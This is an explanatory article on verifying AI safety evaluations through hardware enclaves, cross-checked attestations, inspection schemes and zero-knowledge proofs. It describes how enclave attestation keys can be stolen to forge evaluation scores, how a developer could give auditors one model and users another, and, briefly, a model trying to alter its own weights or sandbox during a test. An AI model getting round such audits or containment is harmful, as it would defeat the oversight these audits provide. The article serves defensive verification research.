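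Enclaves also can't guarantee that an evaluation will produce a result. A host can switch the machine off when a test is going badly, so outsiders need a record of the runs that started as well as those that finished.

### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which run on ordinary processors (CPUs) without a GPU. It ran a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks: MMLU; XSum, a summarising test; and ToxicChat, a collection of real user messages that includes some jailbreak attempts. For comparison, they ran the same copy without an enclave and ran the 16-bit model on a GPU. The last column applies the measured speeds to the 50,000 tokens of the running example.

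| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Time for the running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 CPU cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 7.5 hours |
| No enclave, 4 CPU cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 6.8 hours |
| No enclave, 8 CPU cores | 3.54 | $3.01 | 3.9 hours |
| No enclave, GPU | 202 | $0.12 | 4 minutes |

The prototype therefore cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, but that matches the ratio for the four CPU cores without an enclave ($2.61 to $0.12).

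Most of the gap comes from using CPUs. The enclave slowed the same four cores by only 10%, though it roughly doubled the cost because it needed a larger machine and could use only half of its cores. The extra cost hardly matters for a small test, since the running example costs $2.90 instead of 6 cents. Speed is a bigger problem, because a test that produced 100 million tokens would take one of these enclaves about 630 days.

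Nitro also has a weakness: Amazon both runs the cloud and supplies the enclave technology, so the parties have to trust a single company that could cheat without colluding with a separate manufacturer. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several suppliers' enclaves, so that each party can choose which attestation to believe. This makes the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, since breaking any one enclave would leak them.

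### The audited copy and the full model

The full model, M, may be too large or too slow to run in the audit enclave, so the prepare protocol attests that a second model, M_q, is a quantised copy of M. Schnabl and colleagues treat the audit of M_q as a valid approximation for M, and their inference protocol lets the developer serve either model. If the developer serves M, the user receives a signed statement that pairs the hash of M with a score measured only on M_q.

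In the experiments, the copy scored 7.5 points lower than the other model on MMLU. Much of that gap seems to come from answers in the wrong format, because the copy's score rises by 6 points if those are left out. The gap still matters for a safety test, because following instructions is part of what the test measures.

On ToxicChat, the copy gave 12 toxic answers out of 500 (2.4%) and the 16-bit model gave 13 (2.6%). These counts are too small to show that the models are equally safe. If the two samples are independent, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 1.9 percentage points, so the 16-bit model could be giving toxic answers nearly twice as often as the copy. In a separate comparison outside the enclave, copies at 2, 4 and 8 bits gave 10, 12 and 11 toxic answers. Quantisation therefore seems to have no large effect on toxicity in this model, but it could have a moderate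 one, or affect rarer and more serious behaviour.

A dishonest developer could also exploit the substitution. The full model might misbehave in cases where its quantised copy refuses, and the attestation doesn't rule this out. A developer that knew of such a difference would have an incentive to submit the copy for audit and serve the original. The safest rule is for the enclave to accept only the exact weights that it audited. Developers can then either serve the copy, which performs slightly worse, or have the full model audited on hardware that can run it.

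### GPUs that can run as enclaves

Hardware suitable for auditing full models now exists. NVIDIA's H100, from the Hopper generation, was the company's first GPU with a TEE. It works with an enclave on the CPU, and the two chips encrypt the data they exchange. The GPU signs its own attestation report, which the verifier checks along with the CPU's.

In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs*, Zhu, Yin and colleagues (2024) found that confidential mode slowed language models only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B produced 123 tokens per second on an H100 in confidential mode and 132 in ordinary mode, a loss of 6.9%. The loss on the newer H200 was 8.8%. A 4-bit version of the 70-billion-weight Llama showed no measurable loss on the H100 and a 2.3% loss on the H200. Confidential mode slows the transfer of data between the chips, not the calculations inside the GPU, so it affects large models less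 because they spend more of their time calculating. Several of the researchers worked for Phala Network, a confidential-computing company, but later measurements agree with their result. At 123 tokens per second, the running example takes just under 7 minutes instead of the prototype's 7.5 hours, and the 8-billion-weight model needs no quantising.

Loading a model into the GPU is slower in confidential mode because all the weights have to cross the encrypted link. In *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025) repeatedly switched one H100 between three models and found that throughput was 45% to 70% higher without confidential mode. This would affect a service that audited many models in turn, but an evaluator with one model has to load it only once.

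Asad and Grunseid (2026) give the most detailed figures for NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*. They work for Confidential.ai, which develops software for enclaves. They ran the same models on the same machine with confidential mode on and off. Confidential mode reduced throughput by 1% to 3% when they had configured the software well, and by 30% to 40% with standard software.

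The difference depends largely on how often the CPU sends instructions to the GPU. In confidential mode, each instruction travels through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. A standard vLLM server running a 9-billion-weight model sent about 185 instructions per pass, adding 2.3 milliseconds to a pass that otherwise took 4.5. Software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence once and starting it with a single instruction. The GPU also loses a lot of time waiting for the CPU to read each new token, but moving that work to a separate thread removes the wait.

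Schnabl and colleagues wrote in 2025 that confidential GPUs could not yet work together on one model. Asad and Grunseid used up to eight, with encrypted connections between them. With answers of 2,048 tokens, a model with 229 billion weights lost about 1.5% of its throughput on four GPUs and 3% on eight. The loss on eight GPUs rose to 14% with answers of 256 tokens, because the GPUs exchange a lot of data while processing the prompt, and that stage takes up more of the total time when the answer is short. Safety tests often produce short refusals, so their loss could be close to 14%. Even that would add only about 40 seconds to a 4-minute test.

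Asad and Grunseid measured speed but not security, and they left out the time needed to start and attest the enclave. They also used only one machine. The largest models can need several, and confidential mode blocks the usual fast way of moving data directly between GPUs on different machines.

Some researchers are more pessimistic. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) says running large models entirely inside enclaves is impractical because memory is limited and performance is slow. The Blackwell results cast serious doubt on this for models that fit on one machine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says attestation could be used to prove that a developer ran a particular safety evaluation and got a particular result, but that enclaves on AI chips still need research and development before governments can rely on them. That seems fair, since low overhead doesn't show whether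 an enclave could withstand an attack by a determined company or state.

### Pilots with real organisations

OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* describes the first pilot, in which the nonprofit worked with UK AISI and Anthropic in 2024 to run an evaluation on an H100. They used OpenMined's PySyft, software that lets organisations compute on each other's data without seeing it. The pilot showed that the parts worked together, but neither UK AISI nor Anthropic trusted the enclave with anything secret or valuable. GPT-2, a public model from 2019, stood in for Anthropic's models, and the test was five rows of a biology dataset.

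That changed in August 2026, when Google DeepMind (2026) announced evaluations of its closed model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Trask and colleagues, who include staff from all the organisations involved, published the technical details in November. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit, tested the model on unpublished prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. The prompts, which no model had ever processed, covered weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech, self-harm and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a second test with its own prompts about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google DeepMind couldn't see the prompts or the responses.

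The main purpose was to keep each side's secrets from the other. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) had argued that existing arrangements did too little to protect evaluators in particular. In Trask and colleagues' framework, one party rents the enclave but gains no special power over it except the ability to switch it off. Both parties check the attestation. They can exchange mock versions of the model and the test, so each can write code that works with the other's. They then upload the real versions, and the enclave runs only code that both have approved.

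Approving the code is difficult when it contains trade secrets. If the developer hides part of it, the evaluator can't check whether that part copies the prompts to an outside server. The proposed solution is to let each side black out parts of its code, while the enclave guarantees that the hidden parts call only functions from an agreed list. The list would include multiplying two matrices, for example, but not opening a network connection. The evaluator can then be fairly confident that the hidden code doesn't leak the prompts, without knowing exactly what it does.

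The pilot didn't fully achieve this. Google's model relied on proprietary functions that would have taken too much engineering work to replace, so nobody could inspect all of the code or check it against a list. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Evaluators also couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system to confirm its measurement, because building it requires private signing keys. Its source code is open, though, and outsiders have validated the build process.

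Google also had an unusually large role. It owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report. The general argument for enclaves is that a cloud company and a chip manufacturer are unlikely to collude against a customer. Here, AVERI wanted to hide its prompts from the cloud company itself. AVERI would have been better protected if it had used another company's cloud and verified the attestation reports itself, but Google would then have had to put its weights on a competitor's machines.

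Trask and colleagues report no scores. A score would not have been fully attested, because AVERI's staff decrypted and graded the model's answers, and an outsider would have to trust them to grade and report those answers correctly. Attestable Audits avoids this by grading inside the enclave, but that works only if a program or another model can do the grading. For a test that human experts must grade, the enclave could sign a hash of all the answers, so that an independent grader could later check that AVERI hadn't changed or dropped any.

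The pilots do show that a large developer and outside evaluators will trust an enclave with real secrets. According to Trask and colleagues, the time people spent on legal agreements and code review had replaced computing cost as the main obstacle. They hope that standard procedures will eventually make checking an attestation as easy as looking for the padlock in a web browser. NIST has started working with OpenMined on private evaluations and expects the results to inform voluntary standards.

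They also suggest, more speculatively, that enclaves could contain very capable models during dangerous tests. If a model tried to change its own weights or sandbox, they say, the hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This seems too optimistic, because an ordinary measurement records what the machine loaded at the start, and a later change goes unnoticed unless additional software keeps checking for it. They themselves warn that an administrator could log in remotely and change the program after the attestation, which would go unnoticed for the same reason.

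### Whether the server uses the model in the enclave

Yuan, Snewin and colleagues (2025) argue in *Trust, but Verify* that it is impossible to verify that a server uses the model in its enclave for the requests it receives, because many parts of the server are outside the enclave. A host could keep the audited model in an enclave for inspectors to attest, and send its customers' prompts to a cheaper or less cautious model outside it.

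Yuan and colleagues propose a staked network as an alternative, so they have an interest in the question. They also complained that few GPUs supported enclaves and that CPU enclaves could halve performance, problems that newer hardware has reduced. But their point about the server doesn't depend on speed, and it is correct for how companies usually build servers. A user's encrypted connection normally ends at a load balancer, a machine that decrypts incoming requests and distributes them. The user has no evidence of where a request goes after that.

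The remedy is to end the encrypted connection inside the enclave. Asad, McClurg and Andrade (2026) describe in *C8s* how their system for running attested services on rented machines does this. The system is also a Confidential.ai product.

1. The enclave generates the key for its encrypted connections in its own memory.
2. The attestation report includes the matching public key, so the chip's signature covers both the software and the connection.
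3. The user's software checks the report and confirms that the connection uses the same key.
4. The user sends the prompt. The host can block or delay it but can't read it or reply in the enclave's place, because it doesn't have the private key.

A large service needs more than one enclave, and the one that receives the prompt might just forward it to another machine. In C8s, machines inside the system accept connections only from software with a certificate, which it gets only after passing attestation. Software must also pass attestation to get the keys that decrypt the model's weights. An unattested machine therefore cannot join the chain or load the model. The inference protocol in Attestable Audits follows the same principle and also signs every answer together with the hash of the model that produced it.

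With this design, Yuan and colleagues' objection no longer holds, provided that users make the checks and the attested software sends prompts only where it should. Outside statistical tests can't solve the problem of a developer serving a safer model to evaluators than to everyone else, but this design would help. If evaluators and ordinary users receive attestations with the same measurement and model hash, they are using the same software and weights. The software could still contain an instruction to treat certain accounts differently, so someone independent has to be able to read it. Google's proprietary code would not have met this requirement.

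Hardly anyone can make these checks on a leading commercial model today. Ansari found in September 2026 that neither Google's Vertex AI nor Amazon's Bedrock offered inference inside an enclave through its API, although both companies rent out machines with enclaves. A developer could have its model audited in an enclave now, but customers of those services could not confirm that they were using the audited model.

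Users would also have to trust whoever physically controls the machine. C8s assumes that the data centre will not tamper with its own hardware, and researchers have shown that such tampering can break the protection of current enclaves.

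## Attacks on hardware attestation and the defences

Intel and AMD designed their server enclaves to withstand an attacker who controls all the software on a machine, including the operating system. Memory encryption also protects the data if someone removes the memory modules and reads them elsewhere. However, *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn et al., 2025) points out that both companies' threat models exclude an attacker who attaches a device to the running machine.

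That exclusion is reasonable for a bank that rents machines from a large cloud company, which gains little from the bank's data and would lose customers if it were caught tampering. The exclusion is harder to justify for safety evaluation, because the developer has a motive to fake the result and may own the machine. In Google DeepMind's pilot, for example, Google supplied both the model and the cloud. An owner can spend months attacking its own hardware, and its own employees control physical access.

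### Reading memory without decrypting it

A server's memory sits on separate modules, and data travels between them and the processor over exposed wiring. The processor encrypts everything it sends, but current server chips do so deterministically, which means that the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If E_K(a, x) is the ciphertext of data x at address a under the key K, then

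E_K(a, x₁) = E_K(a, x₂) exactly when x₁ = x₂.

An eavesdropper who doesn't know K can therefore see when a value recurs. If a program stores either "yes" or "no" at one address, someone who has seen both ciphertexts and worked out which is which can read every later answer. Software that signs documents can leak its key in a similar way, because the values it fetches from memory depend on the digits of the key.

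In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues reported in *TEE.fail* that they had done this kind of eavesdropping with a device they built for under $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost at around $170,000. The device, called an interposer, sits between the processor and the memory and records the traffic. They used it on a machine with Intel's highest trust status to recover an attestation key that Intel had certified. With that key, they could sign any attestation they liked, on any computer.

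The attack also undermined Nvidia's confidential computing, which relies on an enclave in the processor to attest to the machine around the GPU. Chuang and colleagues combined forged Intel attestations with a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer, and passed Nvidia's check while running their workloads without enclave protection. They did not need to extract a key from the GPU.

On AMD, they recovered signing keys from a program running inside an enclave, but did not report extracting AMD's own attestation key. This is still serious for an evaluation, because someone who stole an enclave's private key could send false results in its name while the enclave's AMD attestation remained genuine.

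Most of the same researchers had published a related attack, WireTap, a few weeks earlier, and a separate team had published another, Battering RAM.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | September 2025 | September 2025 | October 2025 |
| Type of memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5, the newer standard |
| What the device does | Reads the encrypted traffic | Redirects memory addresses, so that an attacker can read and change protected data | Reads the encrypted traffic |
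| Cost of the device | Under $1,000 | Under €50 | Under $1,000 |
| Enclaves affected | Intel | Intel and AMD | Intel and AMD, and Nvidia through Intel |

The WireTap researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that their attack mainly breaks confidentiality and Battering RAM mainly breaks integrity, but that the outcome is the same. Intel agrees that both can expose attestation keys. TEE.fail matters more for AI because it works on the newer processors that Nvidia's system uses as its trust anchor (SecurityWeek, *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*).

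### Why the manufacturers won't fix it

Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025) lists 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors as the platforms concerned. Intel maintains that physical attacks of this kind are outside the scope of its protection, and it had already described the limits of its memory encryption in 2021. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning any mitigation.

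Neither company could fix the problem with an ordinary update. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that new microcode can't change how the processor encrypts memory. Its older enclaves for personal computers resisted these attacks but supported only 512 megabytes of encrypted memory. The server version supports a terabyte, and an enclave for AI needs the extra space.

Intel recommends a memory-integrity setting on its newer processors against attacks that redirect addresses, such as Battering RAM, but this doesn't stop a device that only reads memory. Programmers can also mix random data into each encrypted block so that a repeated secret doesn't produce a repeated ciphertext. Every program that handles secrets would need to do this, not only Intel's attestation software, because Chuang and colleagues also took a key directly from an application's enclave.

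### What one stolen key can do

Suppose a developer wants to publish the 450 refusals out of 500 without running the test. It buys an ordinary Intel server, extracts the key and uses it to sign an attestation containing the measurement of the approved audit software, the published hashes of the model and the test, and a score of 450. A verifier finds that the signature is correct, the certificate leads back to Intel and the measurement matches, even though no model has answered any of the prompts. The developer can use the same key to sign results for other models, and the server need never have been in the data centre where the test supposedly happened.

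Researchers have already used a key obtained with WireTap to fake proofs of storage on Crust, a file storage network, according to SecurityWeek. Crust's checks depended on the enclave's reports being accurate about work that nobody else had observed, and an attested evaluation has the same dependence.

The forgery looks valid to every verifier until Intel learns of the theft and revokes the key. KU Leuven, where part of the Battering RAM team works, warns that the team's attack leaves no trace. Revocation also casts doubt on honest results from the same machine. A public record can show that a result appeared before the key was revoked, but not that it appeared before the theft.

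A forged attestation can also expose the test. An evaluator that accepts it will encrypt the 500 prompts for what looks like an enclave, but the attacker holds the private key and can read them. Repeating the test on a machine the evaluator trusts can correct a false score caused by a loss of integrity, but it can't restore confidentiality once prompts have leaked or weights have been stolen.

Which secrets are at risk depends on who has physical control of the machine.

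| Who controls the machine | Secrets it could steal | Why it might fake a result |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The test questions | To get a better score |
| Evaluator | The model's weights | To avoid the cost of the test, or to help or harm the developer |
| Independent cloud company | Both | Little reason of its own, though somebody could bribe or compel it |

An independent host has the weakest motive to attack the hardware but has access to the most secrets. Most of the proposed defences accept this trade-off and try to prove that an independent host holds the machine.

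### Proving that the machine is in a known data centre

A standard attestation identifies the software and confirms that the chip is genuine, but it doesn't show where the chip is. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* gives the example of Google, which publishes the firmware for its Intel enclaves. Anyone can run it on a compatible machine at home and get an attestation that looks just like one from Google's data centre. Google was reportedly working on a fix when the post appeared. The post's author works at Ritual, a company building a blockchain that uses enclaves.

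Rezabek and colleagues propose adding evidence from a second chip, the trusted platform module (TPM), which records what a server loads as it starts up.

1. The cloud company issues a certificate for the TPM in each of its servers.
2. The TPM and the enclave separately record hashes of the software that starts.
3. Each produces a signed report.
4. The verifier checks both signatures and confirms that the two sets of hashes match.

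The matching is meant to stop an attacker from combining an enclave report from a machine at home with a TPM report from a machine in the cloud. Rezabek and colleagues proved that it does so in a formal model and built a working version on Google Cloud with Intel processors. The method doesn't yet work on AMD's enclaves because they don't record enough about the software that loads after launch.

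The proof assumes that the data centre is a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", on the grounds that it would lose more than it could gain by attacking its own customers. This is plausible if the developer rents from an unrelated company. The assumption fails if the developer owns the data centre, and it is weaker if the developer is one of the cloud company's largest customers.

A cloud company might be able to attack a virtual machine without touching the hardware. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes BadAML, an attack using the tables of hardware information that a host gives each virtual machine. The tables contain small programs, which the virtual machine runs with access to its private memory. Google doesn't publish signed reference values for these tables, so a customer can't confirm that they are harmless. To keep its questions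 secret from a cloud company, an evaluator would need proof of where the machine is, and software that either measures the tables or refuses to run their programs.

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a separate project with a similar name, keeps a shared registry that links chips' identity numbers to physical locations. To add a machine, the alliance uses measures such as visits by members and tamper-evident radio tags, then holds a majority vote. This is slow, but evaluators with different interests could use the same approach, since none of them could add a machine alone.

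### Endorsement by a trusted organisation

*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, September 2026) proposes a simpler method. Every enclave-capable processor has a unique number, the chip ID. An organisation that guards a machine signs a certificate containing the machine's chip ID. The verifier performs ordinary attestation, then checks that the chip ID in the attestation matches the one in the certificate.

This check stops an attacker who uses a key stolen from another machine, because the manufacturer's certificate ties each key to the chip it came from. In the earlier example, the developer's forged attestation would trace back to the server it bought, which no trusted organisation had endorsed. The check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel machines. The prototype also supports AMD and Arm enclaves, though Sakurai tested the Arm version on an emulator because the hardware was not yet available.

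Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors. AMD lets registered cloud companies obtain attestation keys that identify them as the host. Sakurai's version is more flexible because any organisation can issue certificates for several manufacturers' chips. In AI safety, a government institute or a group of evaluators could endorse a few machines in a guarded room and accept attestations only from those machines.

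Sakurai assumes that the organisation guards its machines properly and that nobody tampered with them before they arrived. A supplier could extract a server's key, remove the interposer and sell the server to a trusted institute. The institute would endorse the chip ID, and the supplier could keep signing forgeries that matched it. Intel provides a factory reset that creates new identifying information, which would help if the institute ran it on delivery and refused to endorse the old identity. An endorsement from the developer's own data centre would add nothing, since it would only confirm that the party under suspicion has the machine.

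Organisations can also revoke their certificates without waiting for the manufacturer. An institute that finds a broken seal on a server could withdraw its endorsement the same day. This shortens the delay between discovering a theft and warning verifiers, but does not help with undetected thefts.

### Guards, inspections and legal orders

All of these certificates depend on physical security. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. The TEE.fail attack took about 15 minutes once the equipment was in place, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. An outsider would first have to get the equipment past these controls and connect it to the right server. KU Leuven gives maintenance staff and large-scale government surveillance as examples of how an attacker might get access.

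An inspector who opened a server could find an interposer only if it was still there, so occasional inspections can't rule out a theft between visits, and one theft is enough. The parties to an evaluation would therefore have to watch the machine continuously from its last reset until the end of the test, using cameras or seals that neither side controls alone. This is practical for a few machines set aside for evaluations, but it would be much harder for every server that a developer uses to serve the public. Users would therefore still have weaker evidence than the evaluator that the model they were using was the audited one.

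Guards cannot protect against a government with legal power over their employer. In 2023 the United States issued more than 11,000 national security letters, which demand records and forbid the recipient to reveal the demand. The post's author speculates that Intel and AMD keep the root secrets of every chip and that such a letter could force them to hand over signing keys. It is unclear whether a demand for records could cover signing keys, but a foreign government would have to consider the risk when deciding whether to trust an American enclave.

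### Using several manufacturers

A verifier could also ask for attestations from several manufacturers' enclaves, as Schnabl and colleagues suggested. Suppose the verifier accepts a result only if all n enclaves report it, and an attacker can break each enclave with probability p, independently of the others. The attacker can forge the result with probability p^n, but can steal the secrets by breaking any one enclave, which has a probability of

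1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 10%, going from one enclave to three reduces the chance of a forgery from 10% to 0.1%, but raises the chance of a leak from 10% to 27%. Splitting each secret between machines, so that none holds all of it, would restore confidentiality, but the machines would have to exchange data throughout the calculation, which is slow.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. Intel and AMD both use deterministic encryption, so a developer that can attack one in its own building can probably attack the other. If both processors are connected to Nvidia GPUs, both audits also depend on Nvidia. Using machines with different owners in different places would therefore add more independence than using different brands of chip in one building.

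Honest audits on different chips can also give slightly different results, such as 449, 450 and 452 refusals. The verifier has to decide in advance how much difference to accept, and a dishonest host could change its score by up to that much without being detected.

### Verification without a chip that both sides trust

Rival states may be unable to agree on any manufacturer or data centre to trust. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronic inspection equipment that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. One proposed design for AI agreements avoids the problem by letting each state use its own computers to check the other's. The only components both have to trust are simple optical parts and enclosures that they can take apart and inspect.

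1. Passive splitters copy the light in the fibre-optic cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside. They contain no electronics that anyone could reprogram.
2. The inspecting state's network tap receives the copy, hashes it and sends out only the hashes. The host state stores the original data.
3. The host also receives a copy of everything the tap sends out, so it can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap isn't leaking secrets.
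4. Later, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random. The host has to produce data that match them, inside a sealed room at its own site.
5. Each state's computers in the room repeat the calculation. The computer doing the work isn't told what answer the host claimed, so it can't simply copy it.
6. If the computers agree, a short answer in a fixed format leaves the room, such as whether the calculation followed the rules.

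Cameras, sensors and guards protect the equipment throughout, and inspectors examine random samples of it. A state could still try to break any one part, but the design relies on the state wanting to keep its cheating secret. Cheating makes sense only if the gain is greater than the probability of detection multiplied by the loss from being caught. Several imperfect checks can deter a state that has to get past all of them every time.

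The number of random checks needed doesn't depend on the size of the data centre. If 3,000 checks all succeed, the inspecting state can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of the calculations were false, whether there were a million or ten billion. But 500 test prompts among a billion other requests would almost certainly not appear in such a sample, so to verify a safety evaluation, the inspecting state would have to ask for the test's own traffic. The hashes would also cover any runs that the host didn't report, though finding those would mean searching far more of the stored data.

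The host must record details such as batch sizes so that the calculations can be repeated exactly. The states also need a procedure for deciding whether a mismatch is a fault or an attempt to cheat. Without one, ordinary faults treated as violations could destroy the agreement, or a cheat could blame the equipment. Servers might also send data past the taps through radio emissions or power cables.

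The largest gap is that the design covers only data centres the inspecting state knows about. A host could run an honest evaluation in a monitored building and develop a more dangerous model in a secret one. Better taps would not reveal the secret building, so intelligence services and inspections would have to find it.

### A testbed in Europe

These defences have had little testing against a determined opponent. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month attempt to provide such testing. The company is fitting verification equipment to two servers, each with eight H100 GPUs, at a government-funded research institute whose machines also do ordinary work. The equipment has to support claims about where the servers are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded.

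Lucid builds the system, and the institute directs the attacks on it. Lucid doesn't see the test plan in advance, and the two have agreed to publish the results even if the attacks succeed. The planned attacks include forging attestations, falsifying power readings and physically tampering with the servers. To meet its targets, the system must detect if the GPUs are moved without authorisation or if network traffic is excessive. It must also estimate computing work from power use to within 10%. Lucid must fix every serious vulnerability the attackers find.

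The system compares attestations with other evidence, including power use, network traffic and a signed list of the jobs the operator says it ran. Someone with a stolen key would have to make the forged attestation fit all of these. This comparison should make a long training run hard to hide, but it is less useful for confirming a short test. The 50,000-token evaluation takes about 7 minutes on one H100, or 0.03% of a day's computing time on 16 GPUs. A power estimate with a 10% error could not show whether the evaluation took place.

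Lucid has not yet announced results. It acknowledges that nobody has worked out how to extend the system from two servers to 100,000 GPUs, that the system can't detect undeclared machines, and that it isn't ready to support a treaty.

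## Zero-knowledge proofs of an evaluation

Every hardware design fails if somebody tampers with the equipment unnoticed, but a cryptographic proof needs no trusted equipment. The developer runs the test on its own machines and publishes the result with a proof, a file that nobody could realistically produce for a false result. Anyone can check the proof, even years later, without access to the model's weights.

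*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists four properties that a zero-knowledge proof of an evaluation should have. In the running example, the proof must show that the model with a given commitment refused 450 of the 500 prompts.

- Completeness: if the statement is true, an honest developer can produce a proof that the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the statement is false, a dishonest developer has only a negligible chance of producing a proof that the verifier accepts.
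- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns that the statement is true, but nothing else about the weights or the calculations inside the model.
- Succinctness: the size of the proof and the work of checking it grow more slowly than the computation itself.

Some proof systems are succinct but not zero-knowledge. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, note that people in the cryptocurrency industry often call such proofs "ZK" anyway. This matters to a developer with closed weights, because a proof that isn't zero-knowledge can leak them.

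### Turning a model into equations

Proof systems check equations between whole numbers, so someone first has to rewrite the model as a set of these equations. Cryptographers call the set a circuit and each equation a constraint.

Fixed-point numbers replace fractions. With a scale of 100, a weight of 0.5 becomes 50 and a weight of −1.25 becomes −125. If the model multiplies these weights by inputs of 2.0 and 0.4, which become 200 and 40, and adds the results, the constraint is

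50 × 200 + (−125) × 40 = 5,000.

Dividing by the scale twice gives 0.5, the right answer. Most of a language model's computation consists of sums like this one. Some steps, such as the exponential in the formula for choosing tokens, can't easily be written with addition and multiplication. For these steps, the circuit includes a public lookup table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that every pair it used is in the table.

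The numbers also wrap around at a large prime, as hours do on a clock. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) uses a prime of about 2.1 billion. If the prime were 101, the circuit would treat 105 and 4 as equal, and a dishonest developer could swap them. The circuit therefore needs further constraints to keep every number within range.

A large model produces billions of constraints, too many for the verifier to check one by one. Many recent systems use a protocol called sumcheck, which reduces a claim about a long list of numbers to a claim about a single number. Suppose the developer has committed to four hidden numbers (3, 1, 4 and 2) and claims that they add up to 10.

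1. The developer sends the sum of each half, 4 and 6. The verifier confirms that these add up to 10.
2. The verifier takes the straight line that starts at 4 and reaches 6 one step later, 4 + 2X, and picks a random X. If X is 5, the line gives 14.
3. Both sides combine the two halves of the list in the same way. The first pair becomes 3 + 5 × (4 − 3) = 8 and the second becomes 1 + 5 × (2 − 1) = 6. The developer now has to show that these two hidden numbers add up to 14.
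4. They repeat this until one number is left, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

A developer who claimed a total of 11 would have to send different halves, such as 4 and 7. The line would then give 19 instead of 14, leaving the developer with another false claim to defend. Two different lines cross at most once, so the developer gets away with the lie in a given round only if the verifier picks the crossing point. In zkLLMPoT, the verifier picks from about 2²⁵⁵ numbers. Each round halves the list, so 23 rounds are enough for 8 million entries.

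For a language model, the verifier works backwards from the output. Sumcheck turns a claim about one layer's output into claims about that layer's weights and input. The input is the previous layer's output, so the process repeats until it reaches the prompt. The developer usually derives the random numbers from a hash of everything it has sent so far, so the proof is a single file and the verifier doesn't have to be online.

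### The first full design for evaluations

Daniel Kang and colleagues suggested in 2022 that users could ask for proof of a model's accuracy on their own test set. In 2024, South and colleagues developed the idea into a complete evaluation procedure using the EZKL toolkit.

1. EZKL converts the model into a circuit and generates two keys: a large proving key for the developer and a small verification key for everyone else.
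2. The developer runs the test in the normal way and saves each prompt and answer.
3. For each item, the developer proves that weights with a certain hash turn this prompt into this answer. The hash is public, but the weights stay secret.
4. The developer publishes the proofs with the score. Anyone can check that they all contain the same hash.

The simplest package contains every answer, so outsiders can recalculate the score or look for problems that the test's author didn't consider. Publishing the answers would be unwise if the test consists of 500 requests for dangerous help. Another circuit can instead check all the proofs, apply the grading rule and reveal only the score. This takes more computation, and someone independent has to check the grading code.

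Running the test and proving it are separate steps, so the developer can publish the answers immediately and the proofs later. South and colleagues call this strategy "predict, then prove". The developer can also generate the proofs in parallel on many machines.

The same keys work after the model's release. South and colleagues worry about a developer that tunes a model for safety, reports the results, and then serves the untuned version because it performs better. In their scheme, users can challenge any answer they receive, and the developer has to prove that the weights with the published hash could have produced it. Proofs cost money, so South and colleagues suggest rewarding users whose challenges succeed. If a share q of answers comes from another model and each challenge costs c, a reward of c/q covers the expected cost of random challenges. For example, if a challenge costs 10 cents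 and 10% of answers come from another model, the reward would be one dollar.

A successful proof shows that the developer has a model that could have given the answer, but not that this model gave it at the time. This distinction hardly matters if many unpredictable challenges succeed, because a different model would eventually give an answer that the audited model could not have given.

### What stays secret and what leaks

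The weights stay hidden, but the circuit follows the model's sequence of operations, so it reveals the general architecture, which Anthropic withholds even from METR. The size of a proof can also reveal the model's width. *NanoZK* (2026) splits a model into parts and proves each separately, and the proof for each part is about 3.6 kilobytes at every width tested. An EZKL proof of the same kind of part grew to over 14 megabytes before the software ran out of memory. A constant proof size hides the model's width, but not necessarily the rest of its design.

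The developer also has to see the test questions, because it does the computing. South and colleagues can hide them from the public by publishing only a hash of the test. In zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to the weights before the auditor reveals the prompts, so it can't train that model on them. It could still use them to train its next model, so the auditor would need new prompts for each model. An enclave can keep the same prompts secret through many tests.

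### The models South and colleagues tried

They tested the method on a range of small models, using ordinary processors and no GPU. The table shows the resources for one proof.

| Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to verify | Proof size | Proving key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest (a set of decision trees) | 80 | 2.9 s | 0.02 s | 26 KB | 276 MB |
| Small image classifier | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s | 15 KB | 390 MB |
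| LSTM (an older type of language model) | 29,000 | 35 s | 0.10 s | 41 KB | 4.1 GB |
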